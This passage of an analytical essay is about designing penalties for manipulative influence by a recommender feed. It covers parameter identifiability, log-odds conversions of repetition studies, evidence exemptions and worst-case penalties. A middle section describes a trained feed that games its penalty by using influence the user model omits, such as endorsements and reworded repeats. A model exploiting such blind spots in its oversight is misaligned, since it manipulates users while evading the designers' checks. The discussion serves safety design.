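| 0.50 | 0.30 | 68.1% | 77.0% | 8.9 points |

The parameters here aren't identifiable, meaning that different values can produce the same data, so the right penalty could be anything from 0 to 8.9 points. Whole theories can also be impossible to tell apart this way. For example, the attitude of a user who averages in new evidence can change exactly like that of a user who is growing used to what she sees.

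The platform could separate these three users by randomly showing the post to some people once and to others eight times. But the first showing delivers the argument and the first exposure together. If the first exposure has an extra effect of its own, as Hassan and Barber's ratings suggest, the designer can't tell from any amount of data on this post how much of the initial movement came from the argument. This matters little if the baseline is one showing. If the baseline is no showings, it matters a lot, and the designer would need another group who saw the claim without the argument.

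Larger models contain more of these ambiguities. In the model of Dalege and colleagues, attention multiplies the strength of the links, so doubling one and halving the other changes nothing. (The paper's numerical example of this raises both tenfold, which would change the behaviour a great deal.)

Even small models can be hard to fit. In *Bias and Identifiability in the Bounded Confidence Model*, Borile, Lenti and colleagues (2025) studied a rule in which two people move a fraction μ of the way towards each other if their opinions differ by no more than ε. They fitted the model to simulated data, using the known starting opinions and a full record of who had influenced whom. Their estimate of ε became accurate with enough data, but their estimate of μ stayed too high. When they estimated both together, they found several competing solutions in some parts of the parameter range.

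*Likelihood-Based Methods Improve Parameter Estimation in Opinion Dynamics Models* (2023) reports that parameter estimates are more accurate when the fitting method calculates the probability of the observed data than when it compares the data with simulations. But if two rules predict the same data, no fitting method can show which is right.

### From rating points to log odds

A designer can't copy b from the repetition experiments, because most of them measured ratings or true-or-false answers instead of probabilities. The next table converts three published results into log odds and puts each value of b into the worked example.

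| Published result | Conversion | b | Penalized shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings on a six-point scale rise by 0.35 per unit of ln(1 + n) | Treat the scale as running from 0% to 100% | 0.28 | 7 points |
| One showing adds 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1 | Treat the scale as a probability, starting at 50% | 0.47 | 10 points |
| One showing has a g of 0.37 | Multiply by π/√3, a standard conversion to log odds | 0.97 | 13 points |

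The three values of b differ by more than a factor of three, and none is clearly right. The first two conversions assume that a rating is a probability, but a rating of 4 out of 6 may mean 55% to one person and 80% to another. The third describes the odds that people will answer "true", not how strongly they believe the statement. Hill, like Augenblick and colleagues, avoided this problem by asking participants for probabilities and rewarding accuracy. A repetition experiment that did the same would give b on the right scale.

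### Influence that the model leaves out

Suppose the designer learns that b is exactly 0.15. The feed can earn its reward of 5 either by showing the post eight times, which shifts the user by 4.2 points, or by showing it once with a film star's endorsement, which shifts her by 6. The user model has no term for endorsements, so it predicts no shift from this one. The two options score the same until the penalty is applied, which leaves repetition with 0.8 and the endorsement with 5, so the feed always uses the endorsement. If it previously chose between them at random, the penalty has raised the average shift from 5.1 points to 6.

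This can happen without any plan to deceive the designer, because training favours whatever scores best and the penalty doesn't count influence that the model leaves out. More precise values of β and b would not fix the error, because it comes from a missing term.

How a model counts repetition can leave similar gaps. If n counts identical posts instead of claims, the feed can repeat a claim without increasing n by rewording it. Belief networks suggest that a feed could also strengthen a belief in magnesium with posts about vitamins that never mention magnesium.

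Adding terms would close these gaps one at a time, but most of the new terms would need numbers that psychologists can't yet supply. The platform could also survey users and compare their beliefs with those of a control group on the baseline feed. If the measured shift is 6 points and the model predicts none, the designer knows something is missing from the model. This check works only for claims the survey covers, and only after the feed has changed people's minds.

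### Whether to charge for good evidence

The penalty in the worked example leaves out the argument's effect because the baseline also includes the argument. With a baseline of no posts, the penalty would cover the user's whole move from 50% to 77%, most of which comes from the argument. One remedy is to penalize only the non-evidential part of a shift. In log odds, the argument contributes 0.88 and repetition 0.33 in either order. In percentage points, the split depends on the order of the calculation. Repetition adds 6.3 points if it is calculated after the argument and 8.2 if it is calculated before.

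The main objection is that somebody has to decide how strong each argument really is. For example, a favourable trial that the feed has picked from many may provide almost no evidence. A rule that exempted anything resembling evidence would exempt that trial too, and training would favour posts that resemble evidence. Human raters could judge the arguments instead, but on political questions they would be deciding which changes of mind a feed may cause without penalty.

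Designers could also disagree about what the penalty is for. An ideal Bayesian who read the argument would move from 50% to 75%. The user underreacts, so without any effect of repetition she would reach only 70.7%. If b is 0.15, three showings raise her belief to 74.8%, almost the same as the ideal Bayesian's. A designer who wants users to have accurate beliefs would welcome the second and third showings. A designer who cares about how people form their beliefs would penalize them, because repetition would have moved her just as far if the claim were false. The second approach is safer for an automated system, since the first would permit any kind of pressure towards whatever the designer believes to be true.

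### Ranges, worst cases and fitted values

A designer who is unsure of b could average the penalty over several plausible values. Equal weights on 0, 0.15 and 0.30 give a penalty of 3.9 points, slightly less than the 4.2 for the middle value alone. Averaging adds no caution here because the penalty rises almost in a straight line with b. If the penalty is the square of the shift, the average is 24.9 against 17.9 for the middle value, so uncertainty raises the feed's penalty by 39%. A weakness of both versions is that the designer has to choose the range and the weights, and two of the three conversions in the earlier table gave values of b outside this range.

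Taking the worst case is more cautious. The penalty becomes 7.5 points, and the feed stops repeating the post. But for a single effect, this only means setting b to the top of its range, so the result depends on where the designer thinks that range ends.

When the feed can choose among several kinds of content, penalizing the worst case also favours well-measured influence over unfamiliar information. Suppose the feed could explain a new trial in a format that nobody has tested. The explanation would probably cause an unwarranted shift of 2 points, but the designer can't rule out 10. The penalty is 10 for the explanation and 7.5 for eight repeats, so the feed chooses the repeats if both earn the same reward.

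The designer could instead keep the hand-written formula and estimate β and b from the platform's own users, by randomly varying how often they see a post and then asking how likely they think its claim is to be true. If their answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, about 900 people in each of two groups would give an 80% chance of telling a b of 0.30 from one of 0.15. *Predicting Polarization Using Personality Traits* describes a similar approach, with a survey experiment on 1,804 people in Germany that mimicked one step of an opinion model.

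Fitting can fail without any obvious sign. When the four models that Moor-Smith and Carpentras tested couldn't explain the survey data, the fitting procedure chose values that froze the simulated people's opinions. In some models it could do this by cutting the number of interactions to almost zero or by having people ignore everyone they met. A designer who fitted the wrong formula to noisy logs could similarly estimate b as close to zero, which would make the penalty vanish. Random assignment makes this less likely because the platform controls who sees what. In contrast, the European survey questions different people in each round, and the simulations relied on guesses about who influenced whom.

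The fitted values also describe how users responded to the old feed. A feed trained against the penalty may show amounts and combinations of content that the experiment never included, a problem that probably also affected Carroll and colleagues' learned model. The platform would therefore have to repeat the experiment each time it retrained the feed.
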